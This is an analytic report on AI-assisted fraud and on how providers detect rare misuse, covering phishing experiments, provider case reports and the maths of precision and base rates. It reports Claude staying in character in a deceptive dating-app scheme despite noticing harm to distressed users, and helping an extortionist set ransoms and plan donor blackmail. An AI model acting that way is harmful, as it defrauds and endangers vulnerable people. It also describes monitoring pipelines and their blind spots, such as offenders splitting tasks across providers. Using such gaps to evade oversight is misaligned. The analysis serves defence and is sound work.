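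Fraud written for one person can evade filters that look for repeated text. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) notes that defenders have relied on recognising the scripts and website text that criminals reuse, and that generative AI produces much more varied material. Hash matching likewise fails on new images. But a large campaign usually still repeats something investigators can search for, such as a sender's address, a payment account or a piece of software.

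### Do people click?

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), is already dated because it used AI models from 2024. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group got a spam email, toned down until email services would accept it. Human experts wrote the second group's email. For the third group, one AI model searched the web for facts about each person and another wrote the message. The fourth group also got AI-written emails, but researchers checked them and sometimes corrected them.

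In the spam group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% in the expert group, 54% in the AI-only group and 56% in the group that combined AI with human help.

The gap in click rates between spam and the other emails is convincing, but the evidence that AI matched human experts is weaker. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for AI alone could plausibly be between 35% and 71%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, offering a place on a research project, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. A formatting accident changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72% of those recipients clicked, compared with about 38% of the 13 who got the email as intended.

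Researching one person and writing to them manually took the researchers about 34 minutes, while the AI did the same work for roughly four cents. The AI's profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. It had some help because participants had given their university and field when they signed up.

A much larger experiment had less favorable results for AI. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Starting with only email addresses, they searched the web for each one and found public information on 4,010 people. AI models then wrote personalized emails to 3,310 of them.

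About 10% of those people clicked. Generic emails got clicks from around 4%, whether a person or an AI model wrote them. But a senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each target, using the same kind of information, got clicks from 24 of the 99 people emailed. On this evidence, AI was much cheaper than a skilled person but less than half as persuasive.

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ in other ways. Some of those employees' addresses were not in use. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, and the click rate in that group averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups. Relative to this more similar group, personalisation raised the click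 rate by a factor of perhaps 1.7, which is still a large increase for three cents an email.

More information about a person didn't make the emails work better. Among people with the least public information, 12.7% clicked, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. The researchers found that models with plenty of material paraphrased and drifted, so fewer concrete details reached the final email. People with large public profiles may also be warier. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, they advise making personal information harder to link together online. This may help someone who can disappear from search results completely, but the click rates give little reason to think that shortening a long profile would help.

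All these rates could be higher outside the experiment. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small open-weight models that were far from the best available at the time. Czybik and colleagues treat the human result of 24% as an upper bound for better models. It's unclear why, since a stronger model may do better than a person can in seven minutes.

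The choice of models also matters because the researchers ran them on their own hardware, so no AI provider could have seen the prompts or refused them. The university's email security would not have helped much either, since its commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers exposed to it. They note, however, that they reused sender names, which would have revealed the campaign once somebody knew to look for them.

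Older people are a greater concern than students and university staff. In 2025, Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. No comparison group received human-written scams, so the result doesn't show how much AI contributed.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people for their opinions of emails instead of counting clicks. Participants found AI emails based on public social media posts realistic, and less suspicious than real phishing emails. Personal detail seemed to matter, since seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. But people read emails more carefully when rating them for a researcher than when clearing an inbox, so these ratings are weak evidence of how many people would be fooled.

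### From a click to a payment

A click earns the fraudster nothing by itself. Heiding and colleagues therefore add a term to the formula, the share of clicks that end in a payment:

$$\text{expected revenue} = \text{click rate} \times \text{share of clicks that pay} \times \text{amount gained}$$

They found no credible estimate of the middle term, so they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. For the amount gained, they used an industry estimate of $136.

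With the median figure, an expert's email brings in $1.73 on average. But it takes half an hour of work, worth about $17 at the average American wage, so the fraudster ends up $15.55 worse off than if he had taken an ordinary job. An AI email brings in $1.72, costs five cents to produce and send, and takes a minute of his time, which leaves $1.09 after counting that minute at the same wage. Nearly all of the difference comes from labour, as in the invented example above.

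The table gives their estimates of profit per hour, after subtracting what the fraudster could have earned honestly.

| Share of clicks that pay | Expert, US wage | AI, US wage | Expert, world average wage | AI, world average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

AI comes out ahead in every row, but the size of the profit depends almost entirely on a number nobody has measured. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes phishing look too profitable.

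Their fraudster is also running a business. They estimate that building the AI system takes 260 hours of skilled work worth about $16,000. At world average wages and the median payment rate, he would have to target 9,878 people to earn that back. Someone who wants one particular person's savings can just open a chatbot, and he is after much more than $136. An afternoon of careful work was always worthwhile for him, so AI changes his costs less than it changes the business's.

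### Conversations and voices

Many of the most expensive frauds against individuals take weeks of conversation, so an email experiment can't measure them. In romance baiting, the fraudster builds a relationship by text message and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The 2025 study *Love, Lies, and Language Models* compared AI agents with human operators over a week of such conversations, without telling participants which they were talking to. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied when the AI eventually made a request, compared with 18% when a human did.

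The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, and concluded that 87% of the labour consisted of routine conversational tasks that AI could take over. They ran romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, which caught none of them. That isn't very surprising, since most of what a romance scammer writes is affectionate small talk.

The comparison with human operators is striking, but it is hard to infer real losses from it. Researchers can't ask volunteers for their life savings, and doing a small favour for a pleasant stranger after a week is much easier than wiring them $50,000 after three months. Real victims also have friends and bank staff who may try to talk them out of sending money.

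Voice cloning has a similar gap between what has been measured well and the crime itself. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid ran the experiments mentioned earlier, in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked to judge whether a voice was real or AI-generated, listeners recognised the AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing.

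A mother who gets a call at 2 a.m. from a voice like her son's, crying and asking for bail money, will presumably listen less critically than a volunteer with headphones, but she can also hang up and call him back. The experiments tested neither the effect of her distress nor her chance to check, so while they establish that the voice is convincing enough, they don't measure how often such a call works.

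### What AI companies have found

Anthropic caught one business that combined long AI conversations with human helpers. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, an app studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Users paid for messages with coins they bought in the app. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 characters powered by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

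About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid by the message, video call or social media follow. They did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on video for a customer who had doubts. The studio's software tracked which customers were becoming suspicious.

Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single conversation. In a few sampled exchanges, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

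A reviewer who saw one of these conversations would have had little reason to object. The studio could be detected because thousands of conversations led back to one operator, a trail that a person running a single fake romance wouldn't leave. Anthropic doesn't report how much money the customers lost. It describes the case as similar to, but larger than, one from 2025 in which someone ran a bot on the messaging app Telegram that wrote dating messages for other scammers.

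OpenAI has found comparable schemes. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026), a Reuters summary of the company's February report, describes a group that used ChatGPT to advertise a fake dating service to Indonesian men. Once a man had joined, the scammers pressed him to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thinks they probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

In another case from the same report, several accounts posed as law firms, impersonating real attorneys, to approach people who had already lost money to fraud. Targeting past victims solves Herley's problem of recognising a good target, because someone who has been defrauded had money, was willing to send it, and now badly wants it back. A fraudster with a list of such people would have had reason to write to each one individually even when it cost $40.

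AI can also affect how much a criminal gains. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who stole data from possibly 17 or more organisations and had Claude analyse their finances to decide how much ransom to demand. The ransom notes quoted each victim's own figures and demanded from $75,000 to over $500,000. One plan Claude drew up included blackmailing individual donors. The main victims were organisations, but a thief with one person's bank statements could ask for the same analysis.

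These cases show that fraudsters use AI for nearly every part of their work. They are much weaker evidence that fraud has grown, because the companies choose which cases to publish and can rarely tell what a scammer would have earned without a chatbot.

### What fraudsters tell each other

Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 AI-related threads from cybercrime forums, covering November 2022 to December 2025, read more than 3,000 of them closely, and later added material up to July 2026. They found that forum users were excited about AI but that it had changed little. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools, and the "dark" chatbots that sellers advertised for crime mostly disappointed the people who tried them.

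Fraud was a partial exception. AI caught on mainly in schemes that were already highly automated, including some romance scams and the sale of sexual chats by people pretending to be someone else. Some forum members used it to talk to more people at once, while others used image and voice tools to deceive fewer victims more convincingly. One claimed that answering in a cloned voice in real time made people trust him.

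The researchers describe forum members discussing a shift towards "boutique, handcrafted interactions" that earn more from each victim. They say that bots have flooded the market, that potential victims have grown suspicious of anything that feels automated, and that some now turn to chatbots for romance, so attention from a real person has become worth more. If they are right, automation may push part of the trade towards the kind of fraud that is hardest to detect, with few victims and a lot of effort spent on each.

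Hughes and colleagues also think that the refusals built into mainstream models help. By late 2024, forum members were complaining that methods for getting round them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. But refusals help less against the fraud discussed here. As Heiding and colleagues point out, a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so the text itself gives a model little basis for refusing. A polite letter from a solicitor or an affectionate good-morning message gives it even less.

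The forum study covers forums that are open to anyone, and the researchers say their data offers "little direct insight" into AI use in corporate or consumer fraud, which they suspect is confined to more professional groups. The study therefore doesn't show that AI fraud is rare. A studio with its own apps, developers and paid staff has no obvious need to ask strangers for advice. The forum posts and the company reports may both be accurate because they describe different people.

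### Why losses may not follow

Fraud statistics don't show how much fraud AI has added. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, cites FBI figures in which reports of phishing rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. Chatbots didn't cause that rise, because the FBI's own annual reports show about 300,000 complaints in 2022 as well, and ChatGPT only came out that November.

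A higher click rate might not raise losses in proportion, because someone who clicks may still stop when a page asks for a password, when a phone displays a scam warning, or when the bank rings to check a transfer. The fraudster then has to get the money out without losing it or being traced. Hughes and colleagues regard such dull work, including cashing out and managing customers, as a main obstacle to growth in cybercrime, and better emails don't remove that obstacle.

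Fraudsters also compete for the same victims, so the extra money one of them makes from more persuasive messages shrinks as others send them too and people get warier. Heiding and colleagues accept that the large profits in their model may not last. Labour savings may also be smaller than the model implies, because many romance-baiting operations force trafficked people to work without pay, so AI can't save them much in wages.

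The effect may still be large. The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests that if attempts were cheaper, scammers would also target people with only $50 or $500 to lose, who may never report it. Banks could look for this by asking defrauded customers for the messages they received and checking whether losses per victim or the kinds of victims are changing.

Safeguards built for mass distribution would mostly detect organised fraud. A carer who wants an old man's savings already knows his bank, his daughter's name and what frightens him. The carer doesn't need a research tool or a list of 10,000 people, and might use a chatbot once, to write a formal letter about an overdue tax bill, so the provider would see only a request for a letter.

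## Why rare misuse is hard to find among a billion users

A carer's request for a letter about a tax bill reaches the provider along with everyone else's requests. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). When misuse is rare among that many users, even a very accurate detector can flag far more innocent people than offenders.

An example shows by how much. The user count comes from OpenAI, but the other figures are assumptions, chosen to be round and fairly favorable to the detector.

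### One detector

Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is targeting someone in a given week, which makes 12,000 people. Assume that the detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 11,400 of the 12,000, but it also flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1.2 million innocent people. Its precision is therefore

$$\frac{11{,}400}{11{,}400 + 1{,}199{,}988} \approx 0.94\%$$

About 1 flagged user in 106 is a real case. For any base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the formula is

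$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

When misuse is very rare, $1-b$ is almost 1, so precision depends on the ratio of $b\,r$ to $f$. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 innocent people, but the assumed rate is 1 in 1,000. Better recall hardly helps, because catching all 12,000 offenders would raise precision only to 0.99%.

The base rate is the least certain assumption. If 1 user in 10,000 were targeting someone, precision would be 8.7%, and at 1 in a million it would be below 0.1%. Victim surveys can't establish the rate because they measure what has happened to people over months or years, not how many offenders used a particular chatbot last week.

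The detector also runs every week. If it wrongly flagged users at random each time, it would flag about 5% of innocent users within a year. It would more likely keep flagging the same people, such as crime writers, divorce lawyers and women describing their own abuse.

### Adding a second check

A provider can run a slower, more careful check on only the users the detector flagged. Assume this second check keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

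| Stage | Real cases left | Innocent users left | Precision | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 11,400 | About 1.2 million | 0.94% | 95% |
| After the second check | 10,260 | About 12,000 | 46% | 85.5% |

Precision rises almost fiftyfold, while the number of missed offenders grows from 600 to 1,740.

OpenAI's automated flags, staff reviews and deeper investigations are stages of this kind. The company acknowledges that its automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance, but its description includes no error rate for any stage.

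The improvement in the example depends on the second check making different mistakes from the detector. The 1% applies to innocent people the detector has already flagged, who are an unusual group. Both might wrongly flag a novelist writing a kidnapper's diary, for instance. Suppose the second check wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary users but half of the innocent people the detector flagged. About 600,000 innocent users would remain flagged and precision would be 1.7%, even though the second check would do very well in a test on ordinary users.

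Shared mistakes are more likely when a company builds both checks from the same model. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes all its classifiers as "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models". Two of them might misread the same quoted threat in the same way, though Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens. A provider could measure this by running the second check on a few thousand of the detector's known mistakes. To reduce shared mistakes, it could give the second check different information, such as the account's history or a victim's report. A human reviewer who reads only the flagged message lacks that context too and may make the same mistake as the software.

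Classifiers that run side by side, each for a different offence, don't correct each other's errors. If ten classifiers each had a false positive rate of 0.1% and flagged different people, together they would flag about 12 million innocent users.

### How sure a provider needs to be

A precision of 0.94% sounds useless, but whether it is depends on what the provider does with the flags. Assume that reviewing a case costs $5 and that catching a real one averts $50,000 of harm. Putting a price on stalking is crude, but it makes the options comparable. Review is worthwhile when

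$$\text{probability} \times \text{harm averted} > \text{cost of review}$$

so the probability has to exceed 5 in 50,000, or 1 in 10,000. The users flagged by the detector pass this test almost a hundred times over. Reading random accounts fails it, because each $5 review would avert only 50 cents of harm on average.

The second check screens out about 1.19 million people, including 1,140 real offenders, or roughly 1 in 1,040. On these assumptions, it saves $5.9 million in review costs but fails to avert $57 million of harm, so by the same rule staff should read those cases as well.

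Privacy is one argument for keeping the second check, because the $5 leaves out the harm to an innocent person of having a stranger read their conversations. If that harm is valued at more than about $43 per person, the second check is worth having. It is also worth having if review often fails to prevent the harm. If review averts any harm in only one in ten confirmed cases, the threshold for review rises to 1 in 1,000, and the discarded group falls just below it.

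The other argument is staffing. If we also assume that a reviewer gets through 300 cases a week, reading everyone the detector flags would take about 4,000 reviewers, while reading only those still flagged after the second check would take about 75. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

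Punishing a user requires much more certainty than reading a flagged conversation, because a mistake now hurts someone. Suppose that a penalty does $20,000 of harm to an innocent person, perhaps by cutting off an account they need for work. With all amounts in thousands of dollars and $p$ as the probability that the user is guilty, the penalty does more good than harm when

$$50p > 20(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{20}{20+50} \approx 29\%$$

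The same score therefore needs a different threshold for each response. The amounts in this table are all assumptions.

| Response | Harm averted if the user is guilty | Cost of a mistake | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $50,000 | $5, which the provider pays for every case | 0.01% |
| Temporary limit on one feature | $5,000, since the user can go elsewhere | $200 | About 4% |
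| Serious penalty | $50,000 | $20,000 | About 29% |
| Referral to the police | $50,000 | $200,000 | 80% |

A mistaken referral could easily be the most harmful of these errors. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but it led to an innocent man's detention if it is false.

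In the example, 46% of the users left after the second check are guilty, which is above the 29% needed for a serious penalty. But some of them may have a 95% chance of being guilty and others a 5% chance, so the provider has to apply the threshold to each person instead of penalising the whole group. It also has to check that its scores are calibrated. If it treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability of guilt, about 90 of every 100 users with that score should be guilty.

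The probability needed to justify a penalty depends heavily on the severity of the harm. The same penalty requires a probability of almost 98% for a fraud that would cost the victim $500, but only 0.2% for a murder, if one values a life at $10 million. A 0.2% threshold means penalising about 500 innocent people for each real offender, which few people would accept, however serious the crime. A small chance of murder is a poor reason to punish someone, though it is a very good reason to investigate quickly.

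### Counting the cases nobody caught

A provider can count many of its false alarms by reviewing what it flagged. The offenders it missed are harder to count because they are among more than a billion users whom nobody has reviewed.

At the assumed base rate, a random sample of 3 million users would include 30 offenders on average. Reviewing all 3 million users would cost $15 million. If the provider found exactly 30 offenders, it could say with 95% confidence only that the weekly total was between about 8,000 and 17,000.

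Finding nothing in a smaller sample is less reassuring than it sounds. If a fraction $p$ of users are offenders, the chance of seeing none among $n$ random users is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If staff read 300,000 accounts and found no offenders, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was no higher than about 1 in 100,000, and all 12,000 offenders could still be among the users.

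These calculations also assume that the staff make no mistakes. If they mistook 1 in 10,000 innocent users for offenders, a sample of 3 million would produce about 300 false cases alongside the 30 real ones.

Measuring the detector's recall is even harder, because the provider has to find the people the detector missed. These 600 people are about 1 in 2 million unflagged users, so a random sample would need 60 million accounts to include about 30 of them.

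Sampling more heavily among users with high scores makes this much cheaper. Suppose 480 of the 600 missed offenders are among the 1.2 million users who scored just below the cut-off. Staff could read a random 75,000 of those accounts, or 1 in 16, and expect to find 30 offenders. Counting each one as 16 gives the correct estimate of 480, and the review costs $375,000. Pinterest corrects its prevalence estimates in the same way.

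The other 120 offenders have low scores, like almost everybody else. Staff who read 75,000 of the low-scoring accounts would almost certainly find none of them, and that result would be consistent with any number of missed offenders up to about 48,000. If staff did find one, they would have to count that person as about 16,000 offenders, which would make the estimate far too high. A provider can therefore learn a lot from reweighting about its near misses, but very little about offenders whose accounts look ordinary. The carer who asks for one polite letter is probably in the low-scoring group, and a reviewer who opened his account might not recognise him as an offender.

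An easier way to check the detector is to use cases that other people discover. Suppose victims and police identify 200 users who targeted someone, and the detector had already flagged 120 of them. That would suggest a recall of 60%, much worse than the assumed 95%. The true recall could be even lower, because offenders who get noticed are probably easier to detect than the rest.

Organised groups are easier to catch than people acting alone because each account they use is another chance to detect them. If a detector had a 20% chance of flagging any one account, and its errors were independent, it would almost certainly flag at least one account in a ring of 50, but it would miss four out of five people acting alone. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a company could have that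 record and still miss most lone offenders.

### What companies publish

OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 has a section titled "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error". In it, the company says that staff usually review the violations that lead to account terminations, and that a new version of its moderation model did 42% better on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how much precision a classifier loses as its threshold is lowered to catch more cases. OpenAI doesn't give the starting value, so the improvement could be from 0.1 to 0.14 or from 0.6 to 0.85.

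Even a published precision figure can be misleading if misuse is far more common in the test set than in real life. The detector in the example would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the users were offenders, but its precision among 1.2 billion users is 0.94%.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may produce better figures on errors in automated moderation. Its standard reporting forms now have space for accuracy, precision and recall, and companies must publish their reports at least once a year, or twice for the largest services, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The Commission put ChatGPT in that top tier on 31 August 2026, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services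 Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no error rates and leaves the detailed data to separate files. Anthropic's EU report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA, so error rates in such a report might not describe private conversations.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
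|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 (Anthropic) | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 (Anthropic) | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 (Anthropic) | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 (Anthropic) | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have started banning people on weaker evidence or become more willing to admit mistakes. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million of the 2026 bans were wrong. That estimate is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. Even if it were accurate, 89% of the bans would be right, a much higher precision than in the example. But many of the bans were presumably for violations that are more common and easier to prove than stalking.

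Most of the child-safety reports Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 came from matching known images, which are easier to find than private abuse. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports, and a classifier for new images accounted for 2,018. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child, the group closest to one-to-one harm. The totals don't show whether such cases are rare on Claude or Anthropic is missing most of them.

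OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC over the same six months, or about 4,900 a week. In the example, reviewers would receive about 22,000 cases a week after the second check, more than four times as many. Most of these would take longer to judge than a match with a known image.

OpenAI refers far fewer cases to the police. It referred just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. Over the whole quarter, that is one referral for every 6 million weekly users. Rijo notes that the company didn't say how many cases involved threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The figure can't show whether the example's 12,000 offenders is close to the real number, because OpenAI refers only cases it considers imminent and credible.

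OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 on how well its safeguards work, but it hasn't said which numbers the report will contain. To estimate precision, outsiders would need the number of flags for each kind of harm and the share that reviewers confirmed. To estimate recall, they would also need to know how many unflagged accounts OpenAI sampled, how it chose them, and how many offenders it found among them.

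## Signals across conversations and across companies

A second check can use a user's other conversations to get information that the first check lacked. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to find out where a named man lives. The user might be a stalker, a process server with court papers to deliver, or a woman who needs her violent ex-husband's address to apply for a court order against him. A classifier that reads only this request can't tell them apart.

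### Six requests in three weeks

In this invented example, a man makes six requests about Laura Beck, a private person he used to date.

| Day | Request | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word a friendly message to Laura Beck, who has stopped replying | He misses her |
| 5 | Say what Laura's latest posts suggest about her mood | He is worried about her |
| 9 | Explain the timetable of the pottery studio she goes to | He wants to take a class |
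| 13 | Make an apology to Laura sound less desperate, since she has asked him to leave her alone | He wants to apologise once and stop |
| 17 | Write a complaint about Laura Beck from an invented colleague, for a short story | He writes fiction |
| 21 | Make a message to Laura firmer, so she learns that ignoring people has consequences | She owes him money |

Each explanation is plausible, but a reviewer who sees the whole list would have to believe all six.

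Laura's name connects the requests, but a recurring name is weak evidence by itself because parents ask about the same child every day. Day 13 matters most because it shows that she has asked him to stop, so any later message is unwanted contact. His tone also changes from friendly to hostile. He asks about the studio timetable, and so about her routine, after she has stopped answering him. The same question would mean little if they were on good terms. The complaint is the oddest request, since a short story rarely needs a real woman's full name, and he could send the text to her employer as fabricated evidence.

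A woman preparing for court might produce some of the same signals by repeatedly naming her ex-husband, writing about him angrily and asking where he lives. The main differences are that the unwanted contact comes from him and that her evidence is real. But a provider has only the user's word for both, and some stalkers sincerely describe themselves as the victim.

A rough calculation shows how much the combination adds. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is targeting someone, and each of the six requests is five times as common among those users as among everyone else. After one request, the probability that the man is targeting Laura is about 0.005%. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, the odds after all six are

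$$\frac{1}{99{,}999} \times 5^6 \approx 0.156$$

which is a probability of about 13.5%. They probably aren't independent, because an innocent person going through a bad break-up might make several of them. If each request after the first only doubles the odds, the probability is 0.16%. On the cost assumptions used earlier, human review is worthwhile above 0.01%, so both figures would justify reading the account, and the single request wouldn't. Neither comes close to the 29% needed for a serious penalty.

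### Reviewing a whole account

In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looks for patterns of this sort. The company built the method for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, where a request to click a button could be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. It works in four steps:

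1. A model condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language.
2. The model reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites interactions that support it.
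3. The model assigns the pattern to a harm tier, guided by examples of harmful behaviour for each tier. It can also flag things nobody listed in advance, and in practice it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.
4. A member of staff reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, they open the cited conversations and a random sample of the others before Anthropic takes any action.

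The random sample protects the user, because a reviewer who opened only the cited conversations would see little except the evidence against him.

For the man in the example, the report might state that he kept writing to a woman who had asked him to stop, that he asked about a place she visits, and that he produced a false complaint about her. It would cite days 9, 13, 17 and 21.

Anthropic's staff compared individual summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. The summaries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model would probably do better. At 96%, if errors are independent, the chance that all six summaries in the example are accurate enough is about 78%.

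A harder problem is that staff judged each summary against its own conversation. "The user asked about a pottery studio's timetable" is a fair summary of day 9, but it omits that Laura goes there, so the second step can't connect it to other conversations. Clio, Anthropic's system for studying usage in aggregate, leaves names out on purpose. Sumers and colleagues don't say whether these summaries keep them. A test for one-to-one harm would have to measure whether the summaries preserve details that matter only when combined across conversations.

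Sumers and colleagues call the account-level reports "highly reliable" but publish no precision or recall for them. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they had found was advertising spam on online marketplaces, which is little evidence that the method would catch stalkers. The method has since helped with more serious cases. Anthropic used it, along with Clio and classifiers, to investigate someone who was trying to access security cameras with leaked passwords. Some of that person's techniques had legitimate uses, and investigators relied on the full context to judge the purpose.

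OpenAI instead gives information from earlier conversations to the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about those conversations in rare, high-risk situations. With these notes, ChatGPT can refuse a request that would otherwise look harmless, or try to calm the user down. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

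In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the rate of safe responses in harm-to-others cases rose by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 40% to 61% or from 60% to 91%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note might make a chatbot needlessly cautious, which is a small harm, but the same mistake would matter much more in a file that staff use to decide on a ban.

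OpenAI doesn't report separate results for stalking or abuse between partners. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch tested whether chatbots comply with requests to justify abuse, including abuse between partners, but not whether a provider could recognise an abuser from months of ordinary requests.

### What fraud and sextortion look like

A fraudster may be charming from start to finish, so rising hostility is a poor signal of fraud. Better signals are several invented identities, several victims approached in parallel, and requests for payment. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that used its models to create fake personas and to write and translate messages to targets. Unusually, the operators of the fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men both typed into ChatGPT themselves and ran an automated chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

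A user who invents people may be a novelist, and one who handles strangers' love letters may be a translator. An innocent reason is harder to find when a user writes to four men as four different women, each with a frozen bank account. But a fraudster with one victim needs only one false identity, so the provider might have to notice that the user describes himself as a 30-year-old man in one conversation and writes as a widowed nurse in another, shortly before he asks for money.

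Even a correct flag can lead to blaming the wrong person. OpenAI points out that people who carry out these scams can also be victims of exploitation, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

The warning sign of sextortion is a user uploading a photograph of a real person and later asking for threatening text. Each request is ordinary on its own, because people edit photos of their friends and landlords write stern letters about unpaid rent. A provider should also keep a record of requests it refused. If a user tries to make a nude from a photo on Monday and on Wednesday asks for a message that mentions "the pictures" and a deadline, the refused request is the best evidence of the message's purpose.

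Potapov warns in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* that a tool used to write sextortion messages may never produce anything that triggers a content filter, because the harm comes from persuasive language that the offender uses elsewhere. She recommends classifiers trained to detect coercion and escalation instead of explicit keywords. They would help only when enough of the pattern is in one place. An offender with several AI tools, as James Strahler had, can make the image with one company's tool and the threat with another's, so each company has only part of the evidence.

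### A test on teenagers' private messages

Researchers can measure the value of context more easily in private messages, where they can read both sides of the conversation. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) draws on 80,053 Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18. Some of the teenagers had risk factors for suicide or had experienced cyberbullying. Software removed names, locations and other identifying details before the researchers saw the text.

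Seven people labelled 14,604 of the messages. Two of them judged each message after reading the ten before it, and a third settled disagreements. The first two gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but nearly all the messages were innocent, so guessing at the same rates would have produced about 96.8% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.112. These figures imply that the two agreed on roughly one in 15 of the messages that either of them flagged. A classifier's score against these labels can't be very precise if people who can read the conversation disagree this much about what harassment is.

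The researchers then excluded messages the donors had sent, leaving 7,528, of which 41 were harassment. They used three messages as examples in the instructions for their classifier and tested it on the remaining 7,525, including 40 harassing ones.

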